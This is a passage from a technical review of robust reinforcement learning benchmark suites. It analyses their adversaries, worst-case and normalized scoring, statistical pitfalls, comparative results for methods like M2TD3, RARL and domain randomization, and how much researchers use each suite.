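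This is weak evidence that the model understood the ant's weaknesses. Uniform noise between 0.2 and 0.8 averages 0.5, so an adversary that always returned 0.8 would produce noise 60 per cent larger on average without understanding the task. A fairer experiment would include that constant attack and an adversary trained for the purpose. A language model is also hard to use in a standard test, because the test changes whenever the provider updates the model.

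RobustRLlib's observation adversary, which may alter a reading by up to 0.02 or 0.05, can't attack controllers with recurrent memory. Those controllers need a different attack, so they are tested differently from controllers without memory.

Any adversary can fail to find the worst perturbation. If the most harmful one it finds leaves a controller with a return of 400, the true worst-case return is 400 or lower. A weak adversary therefore makes a controller look more robust than it is, and a score is hard to interpret without knowing the adversary's limits and how much it searched.

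### Static and dynamic adversaries

Taking the lowest score on the RRLS grid amounts to a simple static adversary, since the physics stays fixed in each episode. A dynamic adversary, which can change the physics at every step, could make a hopper's torso heavy at take-off and light on landing, although no real torso behaves like that. Since it could also choose the same mass at every step, the best dynamic attack is always at least as harmful as the best static one:

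$$\min_{\text{dynamic}} J(\pi) \;\le\; \min_{\text{static}} J(\pi).$$

In robust RL theory, static and dynamic adversaries lead to the same solution when the set of possible physics is "rectangular", meaning that the adversary can choose what happens after each state and action independently of the others. The ranges in RRLS aren't rectangular, because a torso that is heavy in one state is heavy in all of them. Zouitine and colleagues warn that training against a dynamic adversary may therefore produce a different controller from optimizing for the static worst case.

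The dynamic test covered two methods, RARL and NR-MDP. Each trained controller ran for ten episodes against the adversary it had trained with. RARL's adversary changes the physics, while NR-MDP's mixes its own actions into the controller's. The table gives the raw returns, rounded.

| Task | RARL against its adversary | NR-MDP against its adversary |
|---|---|---|
| HumanoidStandup | 98,400 ± 33,600 | 93,700 ± 1,400 |
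| Ant | 2,900 ± 700 | 5,580 ± 640 |
| HalfCheetah | −74 ± 669 | 10,990 ± 474 |
| Hopper | 1,040 ± 160 | 3,140 ± 530 |
| Walker | 3,450 ± 1,130 | 5,170 ± 890 |

NR-MDP has the higher return on four of the five tasks, but Zouitine and colleagues caution against concluding that either algorithm dominates the other, because the two trained on different uncertainty sets. Ranking them by these returns would be misleading, because in the static test, on a grid of masses and frictions, NR-MDP had the lowest worst-case return of all five methods on every task. On HalfCheetah, its controller earned almost 11,000 against its own adversary but −819 at the worst grid point.

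The high returns may mean that the NR-MDP controller learned to resist altered actions very well, or that its adversary was weak. One could find out by freezing the two controllers and training new adversaries of both types against each, so that both controllers face the same kinds of attack.

### Turning returns into scores

Let $G_{ij}$ be a controller's return in episode $j$ under condition $i$, with $m$ conditions and $n$ episodes in each. The mean return under condition $i$, the worst-case return $W$ and the average-case return $A$ are

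$$\bar R_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} G_{ij}, \qquad W = \min_{1\le i\le m} \bar R_i, \qquad A = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \bar R_i.$$

$W$ is the lowest of the per-condition means, so a single disastrous episode doesn't determine it. $A$ depends on where the conditions lie. On the RRLS grid for the walker, for example, it mostly reflects performance on floors with more grip than normal.

With several training runs, the worst-case score can depend on whether researchers average across runs before or after finding the worst case. Suppose one run produces a controller that returns 100 with a light torso and 900 with a heavy one, and another run produces the reverse. Each controller has a worst-case return of 100, so the average worst case is 100. If a researcher first averages the two controllers' returns at each mass, both masses get 500, and so does the worst case. The lower figure is more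 useful to an engineer, who will install only one controller. RRLS appears to find each controller's worst case first, since its tables list worst-case scores averaged over ten runs.

RRLS rescales raw returns so that it can average them across tasks. If $v$ is a method's score, its normalized score is

$$\frac{v - v_{\text{TD3}}}{|v_{\text{M2TD3}} - v_{\text{TD3}}|}.$$

The standard algorithm TD3 gets 0, and M2TD3 gets 1 whenever it beats TD3. On the ant, the raw worst-case scores are −123.64 for TD3, 2,322.73 for M2TD3 and 960.11 for RARL. RARL's normalized score is

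$$\frac{960.11 - (-123.64)}{|2322.73 - (-123.64)|} = \frac{1083.75}{2446.37} \approx 0.44.$$

RARL thus achieved 44 per cent of M2TD3's improvement over TD3.

The unit of this scale varies widely between tasks. On HumanoidStandup, M2TD3 improved on TD3 by only 11 per cent, so small differences in return become large differences in score. NR-MDP's worst-case return there was 25 per cent below TD3's, for a score of −2.22. On the hopper, NR-MDP's return was 92 per cent below TD3's, but its score was only −0.31. NR-MDP's average score is −0.58 over all five tasks, but about −0.18 without HumanoidStandup. The scale also depends on how well M2TD3 did in one set of experiments, so a better-tuned M2TD3 would change every other method's score.

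RobustRLlib instead fixes two reference returns for each task:

$$S(\bar R) = 100\,\frac{\bar R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}.$$

For the hopper, $R_{\min}$ is −20.27, the published return of a random controller, and $R_{\max}$ is 3,234.3, the published return of an expert one. Chen and colleagues don't clip the result, so scores can fall below 0 or exceed 100. On this scale, M2TD3's worst-case hopper return in RRLS, 273.6, would score about 9. The conversion is rough, since the two suites may not run identical hoppers, but it shows that M2TD3, the best method in the worst case, was still far from hopping well, which can't be seen from its RRLS score of 1.0.

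Normalizing scores against fixed references doesn't make tasks fully comparable. On the hopper, a score of 100 means expert performance; on a reaching task, the highest possible reward; and on a lunar lander, the return an ordinary offline learner gets without perturbations. Averaging scores across tasks treats these different levels of performance as equal.

RobustRLlib's headline score is also an average over conditions, taken first over the settings of each quantity, then over the quantities within each task, then over the tasks. This is a little odd for a suite whose stated objective is a worst case. A hopper controller that scored 90 under 23 conditions and 0 under the last would average 86, which would hide the failure. The separate results for Q1 to Q4 help, though each is also an average.

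### Errors in the worst-case score

A grid of test values can miss a controller's true worst case. RRLS varies the walker's friction from 0.1 to 4.0, so ten evenly spaced values that include both ends would start at 0.10, 0.53 and 0.97. A hypothetical controller shuffles safely when friction is below 0.2 and walks well when it is above 0.5, with a return of at least 800 in both ranges. Between 0.2 and 0.5, it switches back and forth between the two gaits and falls, and its return is 100. The grid has no values in that range, so the reported worst case would be at least 800 instead of 100.

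More quantities make such misses more likely. Suppose the region of failure is half as wide as the gap between grid points in every direction, and lies at a random place inside the range. With one quantity, the chance that a grid point falls inside the region is 50 per cent. With three quantities it is

$$0.5^3 = 12.5\%,$$

even though the grid now has 1,000 points. A thousand random draws would do slightly better, at about 16 per cent. A more promising approach is to use the grid as a first pass and then search near its lowest scores, which combines a grid with an adversary. Even this would miss a narrow failure surrounded by good results.

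Noise causes an error in the opposite direction. Each $\bar R_i$ comes from a few episodes with different starting positions, so some conditions look worse than they are by bad luck. Taking the minimum selects for bad luck:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_i \bar R_i\big] \;\le\; \min_i \mathbb{E}\big[\bar R_i\big].$$

To get a sense of the size, take a controller whose true mean return is 800 under all 1,000 conditions, with a standard deviation of 100 between episodes. The mean of five episodes has a standard error of $100/\sqrt{5} \approx 45$. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the lowest of 1,000 such means will on average be about 3.24 standard errors too low:

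$$800 - 3.24 \times 45 \approx 655.$$

The controller appears to have a weakness that lowers its score by 145 points, although it has none. With 20 episodes per condition, the expected worst-case score rises to about 728. A steadier controller, with the same true mean and a standard deviation of 20, would get about 771 from five episodes. The worst-case score would rank it well above the first controller, even though the changes in physics affect neither.

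A finer grid makes the first error smaller and the second larger, so there is no reason to expect them to cancel. The second error, which comes from noise, can be reduced with little extra computation. After finding the lowest-scoring condition, a researcher can run, say, 100 new episodes there and report only their mean. Because the new episodes played no part in selecting the condition, their mean is an unbiased estimate of the return under it, though some other condition may still be worse. Using the same starting positions under every condition should also help, because a bad start then lowers many of the means together instead of just one.

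### Differences between training runs

Two training runs of the same algorithm with different random seeds may produce quite different controllers, and running more test episodes can't remove this variation. RRLS trains ten controllers per method and task, so a comparison between two methods on a task uses a sample of ten controllers each, no matter how many episodes each controller is tested on.

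Results vary widely between runs. M2TD3's worst-case return on the walker averages 2,214, with a standard deviation of 1,330. Zouitine and colleagues acknowledge that high variance prevents statistical conclusions in many of the environments. They cite a "variance" of 3.32 for M2TD3 on HumanoidStandup, but this is a normalized standard deviation. It is the raw standard deviation, 24,317, divided by M2TD3's improvement over TD3, 7,324.

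The raw results allow a rough check of how reliable M2TD3's worst-case advantage over domain randomization is. If the two methods have standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ over ten runs each, the standard error of the difference between their means is $\sqrt{(s_1^2+s_2^2)/10}$. A difference of less than about two standard errors could easily be due to chance.

| Task | M2TD3's lead in worst-case return | Standard error | Lead in standard errors |
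|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2,303 | 240 | 9.6 |
| HalfCheetah | −180 | 317 | −0.6 |
| Hopper | 29 | 67 | 0.4 |
| HumanoidStandup | 7,014 | 12,224 | 0.6 |
| Walker | 896 | 487 | 1.8 |

M2TD3 is clearly better on the ant and probably better on the walker. On the other three tasks, the results are too noisy to tell whether the methods differ. If the true difference on the hopper were 29, reducing the standard error to half that would take about 220 training runs per method.

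Normalized averages hide the uncertainty in individual task results. M2TD3 averages 1.0 over the five tasks and domain randomization averages 0.52, but about two fifths of that gap comes from HumanoidStandup, where the two methods differ by only 0.6 standard errors.

RobustRLlib uses five training runs per method, and three for its Isaac Lab tasks. If its controllers varied as much between runs as those in RRLS, its standard errors with five runs would be 1.4 times as large as those in RRLS, and with three runs 1.8 times as large. Its shared evaluation seed controls the starting positions in the test, so it doesn't reduce variation between training runs.

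## What the suites have found about robust training methods

RRLS, Robust-Gymnasium and RobustRLlib each came with published experiments on robust training methods, while the Real-World RL suite's experiments used only standard algorithms. Few methods appear in more than one set of experiments, and the tasks and scores differ, so the results don't give a single ranking.

### How the methods train

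Six methods matter most for these results:

- TD3, the standard algorithm in RRLS, learns two estimates of the return that will follow an action and uses the lower one, which guards against overconfidence.
- With domain randomization, the controller doesn't observe the physical parameters, so it has to learn a way of moving that works reasonably well across the range.
- RARL trains the controller against an adversary that pushes on the robot's body.
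- NR-MDP's adversary interferes with the controller's actions instead, so the controller learns to cope with commands that go partly wrong.
- M2TD3 extends TD3 by making its return estimate depend on the physical parameters as well as on the state and action. This estimate guides its search for the worst physics.
- ATLA's adversary alters the controller's observations within a set limit. An extended version, ATLA-SA, adds a memory of the last 100 steps and a penalty for changing an action much when a reading changes slightly.

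### Worst-case and average-case results in RRLS

Zouitine and colleagues compared all of these except ATLA on five tasks. They built every method on TD3, trained ten controllers per method and task for 5 million steps each, and used the ranges that vary three physical quantities at once. Each cell below gives the worst-case score, then the average-case score, both normalized so that TD3 is 0 and M2TD3 is 1.

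| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | HumanoidStandup | Walker | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2TD3 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| Domain randomization | 0.06 / 1.65 | 1.07 / 2.31 | 0.86 / 2.08 | 0.04 / 1.15 | 0.57 / 1.22 | 0.52 / 1.68 |
| RARL | 0.44 / 0.69 | 0.13 / −1.30 | 0.50 / −0.99 | 0.44 / 0.47 | 0.12 / −0.35 | 0.33 / −0.30 |
| TD3 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
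| NR-MDP | −0.25 / 0.44 | −0.10 / −0.58 | −0.31 / −0.85 | −2.22 / −0.83 | −0.04 / −1.08 | −0.58 / −0.58 |

The raw returns imply 0.54, not 0.44, for NR-MDP's average-case score on the ant, but this would raise its mean only to −0.56.

M2TD3 has the highest mean score in the worst case and domain randomization has the highest mean score in the average case, in line with each method's goal. The trade-off can be large. On the ant, controllers trained with domain randomization scored 7,501 on average but only 20 in their worst condition, while those trained with M2TD3 scored 5,577 and 2,323. Domain randomization is therefore the better choice for this robot only if occasional failures are acceptable.

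M2TD3 has a clear worst-case lead over domain randomization only on the ant. The average-case evidence is stronger and favors domain randomization, which leads by more than four standard errors on the ant, HalfCheetah and hopper, but by less than one on the other two tasks.

RARL had a higher worst-case return than TD3 on all five tasks but a lower average return on three. On the hopper, RARL's controllers earned 170 in their worst condition and 276 on average, compared with 69 and 733 for TD3's. RARL's controllers were more consistent there mainly because they performed poorly in almost every condition. Zouitine and colleagues warn, based on results like this, that robust methods can produce controllers of little practical use. On the walker, however, RARL's return settled only towards the end of training, so 5 million steps may have been too few.

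Their written comparison of RARL with domain randomization swaps the tasks on which each method does better in the worst case. The text puts RARL ahead on HalfCheetah, the hopper and the walker, but the scores show domain randomization ahead on those three and RARL ahead on the ant and HumanoidStandup.

Zouitine and colleagues also suggest that domain randomization matched M2TD3 on HalfCheetah because the robot is so well balanced, even with altered mass or friction, that it doesn't need training aimed at the worst case. This explanation is only partly convincing, because TD3's HalfCheetah controllers earned 2,351 on average but −546 in the worst condition. The robot does need some preparation for changed physics, though random variation may be enough.

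### Whether the ranges favoured M2TD3

M2TD3 may have ranked first partly because the test ranges come from its inventors' experiments. The inventors presumably chose its settings with those ranges in mind, and Zouitine and colleagues used the inventors' code. M2TD3 also trained on the quantities that the test varies, whereas NR-MDP trained against altered actions and RARL, as Zouitine and colleagues describe it, against forces. A controller trained only against forces might reasonably fail when the robot's torso loses nearly all its mass.

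However, Pinto and colleagues intended RARL's forces to prepare a controller for errors in mass and friction, so RRLS tests something RARL was supposed to do, although over much wider ranges. RRLS is a much less natural test of NR-MDP. NR-MDP came last because training with altered actions didn't carry over to altered bodies, but that result is little evidence of how well it handles a faulty motor.

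The objection is weaker against the comparison with domain randomization, which trained on the same ranges as M2TD3. On the ant, the two methods' worst-case returns still differed by about 2,300, and familiarity with the range can't explain that difference. The methods also differed in some implementation details, such as batch size (100 versus 256 samples), which could account for some of the difference, but probably not most of it.

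The force ranges in RRLS would allow a better check, because RARL should have the advantage on them, but Zouitine and colleagues didn't publish a comparison of all five methods on these forces. If M2TD3 kept its worst-case lead there after training only on masses and friction, the objection would be much weaker. If RARL overtook it, the published ranking would seem to reflect how closely each method's training perturbations matched the test.

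### The Robust-Gymnasium experiments

Gu and colleagues ran ten algorithms in small groups, with a different test for each group. They used three training runs per setting for single controllers and usually five for multi-agent tasks, and reported the results as learning curves. The main experiments, apart from the language-model attack, were as follows.

| Algorithms | Task | Perturbation | Result |
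|---|---|---|---|
| PPO and SAC (standard) | HalfCheetah | Noise on observations or actions | Return fell; for PPO, more noise did more harm |
| PPO | Ant | Action perturbations of size 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1 every 50 steps | Larger perturbations did more harm |
| OMPO (robust) | Ant | Changing gravity and wind | Return fell significantly |
| OMPO | Hopper | Changing torso and foot length | Return fell significantly |
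| RSC, ATLA and DBC (robust) | Robot arm opening a door or lifting an object | Linked changes to the scene | RSC was the most stable |
| PCRPO and CRPO (safety-constrained) | Walker | Noise of 0.15 or 0.3 on actions or on the safety cost | CRPO deteriorated quickly; PCRPO held up better |
| MAPPO and IPPO (multi-agent) | HalfCheetah split between two controllers | Noise on observations, actions or rewards | Both deteriorated |

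In further tests, MAPPO lost less when the noise affected only some of its agents. PPO on the ant lost more when noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 was added to its observations every 50 steps rather than every 100. PCRPO's advantage was limited, since both safety-constrained algorithms lost return when Gu and colleagues added noise of 0.3 to the walker's observations.

These experiments show that noise makes ordinary algorithms perform worse, but they provide little evidence about which robust method to use. The four robust algorithms were trained with the perturbations active, so the results don't show how they would handle a change that first appears after training. RSC, ATLA and DBC were compared only with one another, so it is unclear whether any of them beat a standard algorithm on those tasks.

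RSC was also tested on tasks that suited it. It learns which parts of the state affect the reward, then generates artificial experience in which the irrelevant parts vary. In the door task, the door's distance and the height of its handle changed together, as did the object's position and colour in the lifting task. A controller can easily learn to rely on such coincidences, which RSC is designed to prevent. ATLA's adversary instead makes small changes to readings, in this case up to 0.01, which do little to prepare a controller for a door in a different place.

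OMPO's return on the ant may have fallen partly because gravity was stronger than normal, and not only because it varied. Gu and colleagues varied gravity as a wave around 14.7 metres per second squared, one and a half times the normal 9.81. The wave's minimum was about 9.81, so the ant was heavier than usual for almost the whole experiment. The code includes a setting that holds gravity at 14.7, and a run with that setting would separate the two causes.

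### What RobustRLlib compared

Chen and colleagues give several totals for their algorithms, depending on the experiment.

| Total | What it includes |
|---|---|
| 23 | The whole library: 6 standard, 15 robust and 2 robust safe algorithms |
| 17 | The 15 robust and 2 robust safe algorithms |
| 20 | The main comparison: 6 standard and 14 robust |
| 16 | The tests of individual kinds of perturbation: 2 standard and 14 robust |
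| 5 | The humanoid and drawer tests |

The library has 15 robust algorithms, including two versions each of RARL and domain randomization. The total of 13 in an appendix fits if each of those two methods is counted once. The main comparison has 14 because one version of domain randomization, built on PPO, ran only on the robots.

Of the 273 perturbation configurations, 220 are in the main comparison, 44 are in the individual tests, and nine are in a final group that includes the compound tests. Half of the 220 are for online methods, which learn by acting in the simulator, and half are for offline methods. The hopper, HalfCheetah and walker appear in both halves with the same 72 changes, so the main comparison contains 148 different task changes. Nearly all of these changes alter the physics. Only eight configurations, in the two maze tasks, alter actions, and none alters observations or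 timing.

### The main comparison

Chen and colleagues found that the robust algorithms scored on average 10.3 points higher than the standard ones under the mildest perturbations and 5.1 points higher under the strongest, on a scale where 100 is usually expert or near-best performance. Both groups did worse as the perturbations grew.

A shrinking lead under harder conditions doesn't prove that the robust methods failed, even though one might expect their lead to grow, because gaps tend to close when all scores fall. If robust algorithms scored 60 and standard ones 50 under mild changes, and then 30 and 25 under severe changes, the lead would halve even though both groups had kept half their score. In that example, though, the robust algorithms would be better controllers but no more robust than the standard ones. Comparing each algorithm with its own nominal score would show how much of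 the 10.3 points comes from robustness.

The lead also depends on which algorithms belong to each group. Chen and colleagues therefore also compared each robust method with the standard algorithm it builds on, where the library includes that algorithm. The table shows both comparisons, with 95 per cent intervals for the second that reflect variation between training runs.

| Group of robust methods | Lead over all standard algorithms | Gain over own base algorithm | Methods with a match |
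|---|---|---|---|
| Online, changed learning rule (ATLA, ATLA-SA, RSC) | 9.5 | 5.5 (2.8 to 8.3) | 3 |
| Online, changed simulator (RARL, domain randomization) | 9.6 | 6.6 (3.8 to 9.6) | 2 |
| Offline, changed learning rule | 2.9 | 3.8 (0.8 to 6.4) | 1 |
| Offline, changed data | 7.6 | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.1) | 1 |
| Offline, learned model of future states | 9.8 | 2.5 (−0.3 to 4.9) | 3 |

The last group has the largest lead over the standard algorithms, but its lead over IQL, the offline algorithm on which all three of its methods build, is only about a quarter as large. The online gains are larger and more certain. Chen and colleagues suggest that a fixed dataset may contain too little relevant experience for offline methods to learn from, and that the methods' cautious updates may limit them further.

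Even the online gains aren't purely due to robust training. ATLA and ATLA-SA trained for about 5 million steps, while PPO, their base algorithm, trained for 2 million. Chen and colleagues defend this by pointing out that the original ATLA paper used the same step counts. That makes their results comparable with that paper's, but it doesn't show how PPO would have performed with 5 million steps. The offline method RORL also made 3 million updates on the walking and running tasks, against 1 million for most of its competitors. Chen and colleagues picked ATLA-SA and RORL as the strongest methods for their compound tests, so a rerun with equal amounts of training would be valuable.

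### Declared targets and actual strengths

Robust methods are usually presented as protecting against a particular kind of perturbation, such as altered physics or corrupted observations. To test whether methods do best against the perturbations they target, Chen and colleagues ran both online and offline methods through 22 settings on the hopper. The settings include observation noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, motors at 80 per cent of their strength, pushes of 60 newtons, and delays of up to 16 milliseconds.

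Domain randomization built on SAC did best under altered physics and delayed actions, while ATLA-SA did best under altered observations and actions. The best offline method varied with the kind of perturbation. Chen and colleagues conclude from this that the kind of perturbation a method is said to target doesn't reliably predict where it performs best.

The two online leaders lead on their declared targets, physics and observations respectively, but each also leads on a type of perturbation it doesn't target. A plausible reason for ATLA-SA is that a controller that receives a wrong reading usually issues a wrong command, so practice with altered observations is also practice with altered actions. The stronger evidence for the conclusion is that other methods with the same targets didn't lead. For example, RARL also targets altered physics, but domain randomization beat it there.

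ATLA-SA leads on observations, but two of the five observation settings are adversarial, and the suite's standard attack can't be used on ATLA-SA because it has recurrent memory. The other three settings use random noise, so they don't have this problem. All of these results come from one robot with three motors, and Chen and colleagues say that the ranking depends on the task and the perturbation.

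### A humanoid, a drawer and a vision-language-action model

For the humanoid and drawer tests, Chen and colleagues compared PPO with four algorithms that build on it: domain randomization, ATLA, RAMU and SPiDR. The last two are robust safe methods, which try to earn a high return while keeping a safety cost within a budget. RAMU gives extra weight to bad outcomes when it estimates future rewards and costs. SPiDR trains on randomized physics and adds to the estimated cost wherever different versions of the physics lead to different predictions. Each algorithm had three training runs and 128 test episodes per condition.

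Chen and colleagues tested controllers on a humanoid walking task. They measured return outside the training ranges and the share of episodes in which the humanoid stayed upright for 20 seconds with actions delayed by 20 to 80 milliseconds. The two controllers with the highest returns survived only about a quarter of the episodes with delays. SPiDR had the highest survival rate.

In the drawer task, a robot arm had to pull a drawer open by more than 30 centimetres under 14 altered conditions, such as a heavier cabinet or a stiffer drawer. Domain randomization and SPiDR both had success rates of about 99.6 per cent. A cost related to the arm's joint limits also accumulated over each episode, with a budget of 20. SPiDR stayed within the budget in 84 per cent of episodes, and domain randomization in none.

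These two controllers would look equal if compared on success alone, although one of them broke the joint-limit budget every time. But the domain randomization controller was trained without the budget and might exceed it on an unaltered drawer too, so the result doesn't show that perturbations made it unsafe. Testing an algorithm trained with the budget but without any robust method would show how much of SPiDR's 84 per cent comes from including the budget in training.

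The third test used a single controller, $\pi_{0.5}$, a vision-language-action model that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned it on demonstrations of two arms inserting a battery into a computer mouse, then altered eight factors one at a time. The controller kept 95 per cent of its nominal performance under the largest change in gravity but 33 per cent under the strongest blur. Changes in brightness altered the images about seven times as much as the blur did but had almost no effect on performance, so the amount of change in the image was a poor predictor of the harm.

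The test scores controllers on how closely the arms followed a recorded demonstration, so a controller that inserted the battery by another route could score badly. The test also includes no robust training method for comparison. Its perturbation sizes are better founded than most, because the second of its four levels matches the action delay (83 milliseconds) and command noise (0.02 radians) estimated from the physical robot's logs.

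### Agreement between the suites

Few methods allow a direct check of one suite against another.

| Method | RRLS | Robust-Gymnasium | RobustRLlib |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | Best average-case score, second in the worst case | Not tested | Best online method under altered physics and late actions |
| RARL | Above TD3 in the worst case, below it on average | Not tested | In a group with a positive average gain |
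| M2TD3 | Best worst-case score | Not tested | Not tested |
| NR-MDP | Last on both scores | Not tested | Not tested |
| ATLA | Not tested | Less stable than RSC | Extended version best under altered observations and actions |
| RSC | Not tested | Most stable of three | Offline version no better than its base algorithm |

The best-supported finding is that training on varied physics helps when the physics later changes. RRLS and RobustRLlib both support it, although they use different base algorithms, ranges and scores. RRLS tests over the same range it trains on, so its result is unsurprising. The hopper tests in RobustRLlib are more demanding because they include pushes and weak motors that were not part of the domain-randomized training.

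RSC's results show how much a method's ranking can depend on the test. RSC did best when the test consisted of misleading coincidences in a scene, but its offline version showed no measurable gain when the test consisted almost entirely of altered physics. The training data and base algorithm also differed, but the results are consistent with RSC helping with misleading coincidences and not with other problems.

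Only RRLS has so far shown a poor average return for RARL. RobustRLlib's 6.6-point gain came from RARL combined with domain randomization, so RARL could have contributed much of it or very little. The two suites also used different base algorithms for RARL and different limits on the adversary's force.

Several of the winning methods have ties to the suites used to test them. RRLS uses ranges from the work on M2TD3. Two of RSC's inventors, Laixi Shi and Yuejie Chi, helped write the Robust-Gymnasium paper, whose first author, Shangding Gu, also led the work on PCRPO. SPiDR appears to share an author with RobustRLlib. These ties aren't evidence of unfair testing, since researchers naturally include methods they know how to run, and the winners of RobustRLlib's hopper tests came from other groups. But they make M2TD3, RSC, PCRPO and SPiDR the methods that most need independent tests. The need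 is greatest for M2TD3, because neither later suite included it and the evidence for its worst-case lead still comes from a single set of experiments.

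## Whether researchers use these suites

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues released the Real-World RL suite so that researchers could test algorithms quickly and reproducibly on difficulties common in real systems. Researchers can take up a suite in at least four ways:

- citing it, perhaps only in a list of related work
- running its code, with whatever tasks and perturbations suit them
- reporting results on its published levels, such as Easy, Medium and Hard, without changing them
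- improving on its baselines at those levels

Readers can compare scores across papers only when researchers do the third or fourth.

### Citations and repository activity

Citation counts are a poor measure of how many people use the Real-World RL suite. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues said their main goal was to define the difficulties of real systems more clearly, so an author may cite them for the definitions without using the software. Citations are also split between papers. Google Research asks users to cite the 2020 paper, but *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), which introduces an offline benchmark using the game StarCraft II, cites a 2019 one. Citations can also be critical. *AlphaStar Unplugged* dismisses the suite and two other offline benchmarks as too small and synthetic to capture the challenges of offline learning in the real world.

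Google Research created the suite's code repository on 23 March 2020 and last updated it on 11 August 2020. By 31 March 2025, 352 people had starred (bookmarked) it and 29 had made their own copies. An undated listing, SourcePulse's *realworldrl_suite*, shows 364 stars and no new issues or proposed changes in the preceding 30 days. Maintenance evidently stopped early, although a few people still discover the suite. The number of people who run it could be much higher or lower than these figures, since people can star code without installing it and vice versa.

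### Papers that ran the Real-World RL suite

Some researchers have used the suite through recorded data. RL Unplugged, a 2020 collection of offline datasets, draws on the Real-World RL suite and three others, according to *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Four of the suite's seven authors also worked on RL Unplugged, so the collection is weak evidence of outside interest. But it lets other people train on the suite's perturbed tasks without installing the suite, and repository figures would not count them.

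Later in 2020, Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues presented an algorithm for controllers that must respect constraints even when the physics differs from that in training (*Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*). They tested it on several of the suite's tasks. All eight authors worked at DeepMind, and two, Mankowitz and Paduraru, had helped write the suite.

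*Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (Hubert et al., 2021) reports the clearest improvement on the baselines. It extends MuZero, a DeepMind algorithm that learns a model of its task and uses it to search through possible future actions. The original MuZero includes every available action in its search, which is impossible when an action is a set of continuous torques. The extended version, Sampled MuZero, includes only a few actions drawn from its current controller. In the board game Go, sampling 50 of the 362 possible actions nearly matched the strength of the full search. On the Real-World RL suite, Sampled MuZero beat the baselines at Easy, Medium and Hard.

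Hubert and colleagues tested Sampled MuZero, which isn't a robust training method, on Go, an Atari game and several sets of control tasks to show that it works in many settings. They preferred standard benchmarks with clear baselines, and the suite had published scores for D4PG and DMPO. However, they worked at DeepMind, as did several of the suite's authors, so this result doesn't show that the levels had spread beyond that organization.

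*Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Queeney and Benosman, 2023), which shares no author with the suite, introduced RAMU, one of the two robust safe methods that RobustRLlib later included. For every step recorded in training, RAMU generates five alternative outcomes, in which each component of the state changes by up to 20 per cent more or less than it actually did. It then gives extra weight to the worse outcomes.

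They used five of the suite's tasks. They trained each controller for 1 million steps in a single environment, then froze it and tested it in a range of perturbed environments. A controller passed if its safety cost, which rises by 1 at each step that violates the constraints, averaged at most 100 per 1,000-step episode.

| Method | Share of tests passed | Return relative to ordinary safe training |
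|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safe training | 51% | 1.00 |
| RAMU | 80% | 1.08 |
| Domain randomization, same quantity as the test | 76% | 1.14 |
| Domain randomization, different quantity | 55% | 1.02 |
| Training against an adversary that alters actions | 82% | 1.05 |

The two results for domain randomization are the most useful for judging robust methods in general. Domain randomization helped a great deal when training varied the quantity that the test later changed, but barely helped when training varied a different one. RRLS's published experiments can't show this difference, because they train domain randomization on the same quantities and ranges that they test.

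So an independent group got an informative result from the suite. But readers can't compare RAMU's scores with the published ones for D4PG and DMPO, because those algorithms learned while the perturbations were active and trained for 30,000 episodes, whereas RAMU's 1 million steps are only 1,000 episodes.

| Work | What it used | Furthest kind of use | Link to the suite's authors |
|---|---|---|---|
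| RL Unplugged (2020) | Episodes recorded on the suite's tasks | Running the code | Four shared authors |
| Mankowitz and colleagues (2020) | Several tasks, for constrained learning | Running the code | Two shared authors |
| Hubert and colleagues (2021) | Easy, Medium and Hard | Improving on the baselines | Same employer |
| Queeney and Benosman (2023) | Five tasks with safety constraints | Running the code | No shared author |

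Both papers on robust training methods dealt with constraints, which the Easy, Medium and Hard tests leave out. The suite's combination of constraints and changeable physics may be why they used it. There are probably other users, since these four are only the ones that are easy to trace.

### Uptake of the newer suites

There is less evidence that researchers use RRLS. Gu and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both cite it, but neither group ran its tests. The groups share members, including Laixi Shi, who had already written a theory paper with Matthieu Geist, who co-wrote RRLS. Such ties are normal in a small field, but they make the citations weaker evidence that the suite is widely known. RRLS may have users outside these groups, and it has had four fewer years than the Real-World RL suite to attract them.

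At least one other suite, RobustRLlib, keeps Robust-Gymnasium's interface for random noise. Shi and Shangding Gu worked on both suites, so this reuse is closer to continued development than to outside adoption. RobustRLlib appeared only in October 2026, so it is too early to expect researchers to have adopted it.

Chen and colleagues cite all three earlier suites and compare their features in detail, but they report no results on another suite's published levels. They adapted their combined perturbations from robotics papers instead of running the Easy, Medium and Hard tests, perhaps with good reason, since those papers describe physical robots. But people who build suites know the earlier ones better than almost anyone. If they don't run the older tests, a researcher with a new training method has little reason to.

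Five suites have appeared since the start of 2024: RRLS, Robust-Gymnasium, RobustRLlib, ODRL and *RoAd-RL*. The comparison by Chen and colleagues also includes the last two. ODRL (2024) tests controllers transferred between environments with different physics. In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) train a standard algorithm, place an attack and a defence between the observation and the controller, and measure how much the return falls.

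### Claims that no standard exists

Researchers introducing new suites have repeatedly written that robust reinforcement learning has no standard benchmark. In June 2024, Zouitine and colleagues wrote that the field "lacks standardized benchmarks", and cited a 2022 review on how this harms reproducibility. They discuss fifteen other reinforcement learning benchmarks but don't cite the Real-World RL suite, although they do cite RL Unplugged, which contains data recorded from that suite.

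Eight months later, Gu and colleagues called the absence of standardized benchmarks "a key bottleneck to progress". They wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, RRLS was the only existing benchmark designed specifically for testing robustness. They don't cite the Real-World RL suite either, although it had offered noisy observations, noisy actions and changing physics for almost five years.

A reasonable defence of RRLS is that researchers lacked a benchmark for worst-case performance over a fixed range of physics. Zouitine and colleagues define robust learning by the worst case, while the Real-World RL suite's published tests report mean returns during training. The defence is weaker for Gu and colleagues, who mostly score controllers by their ordinary performance in the deployment environment and mention the worst case as an alternative.

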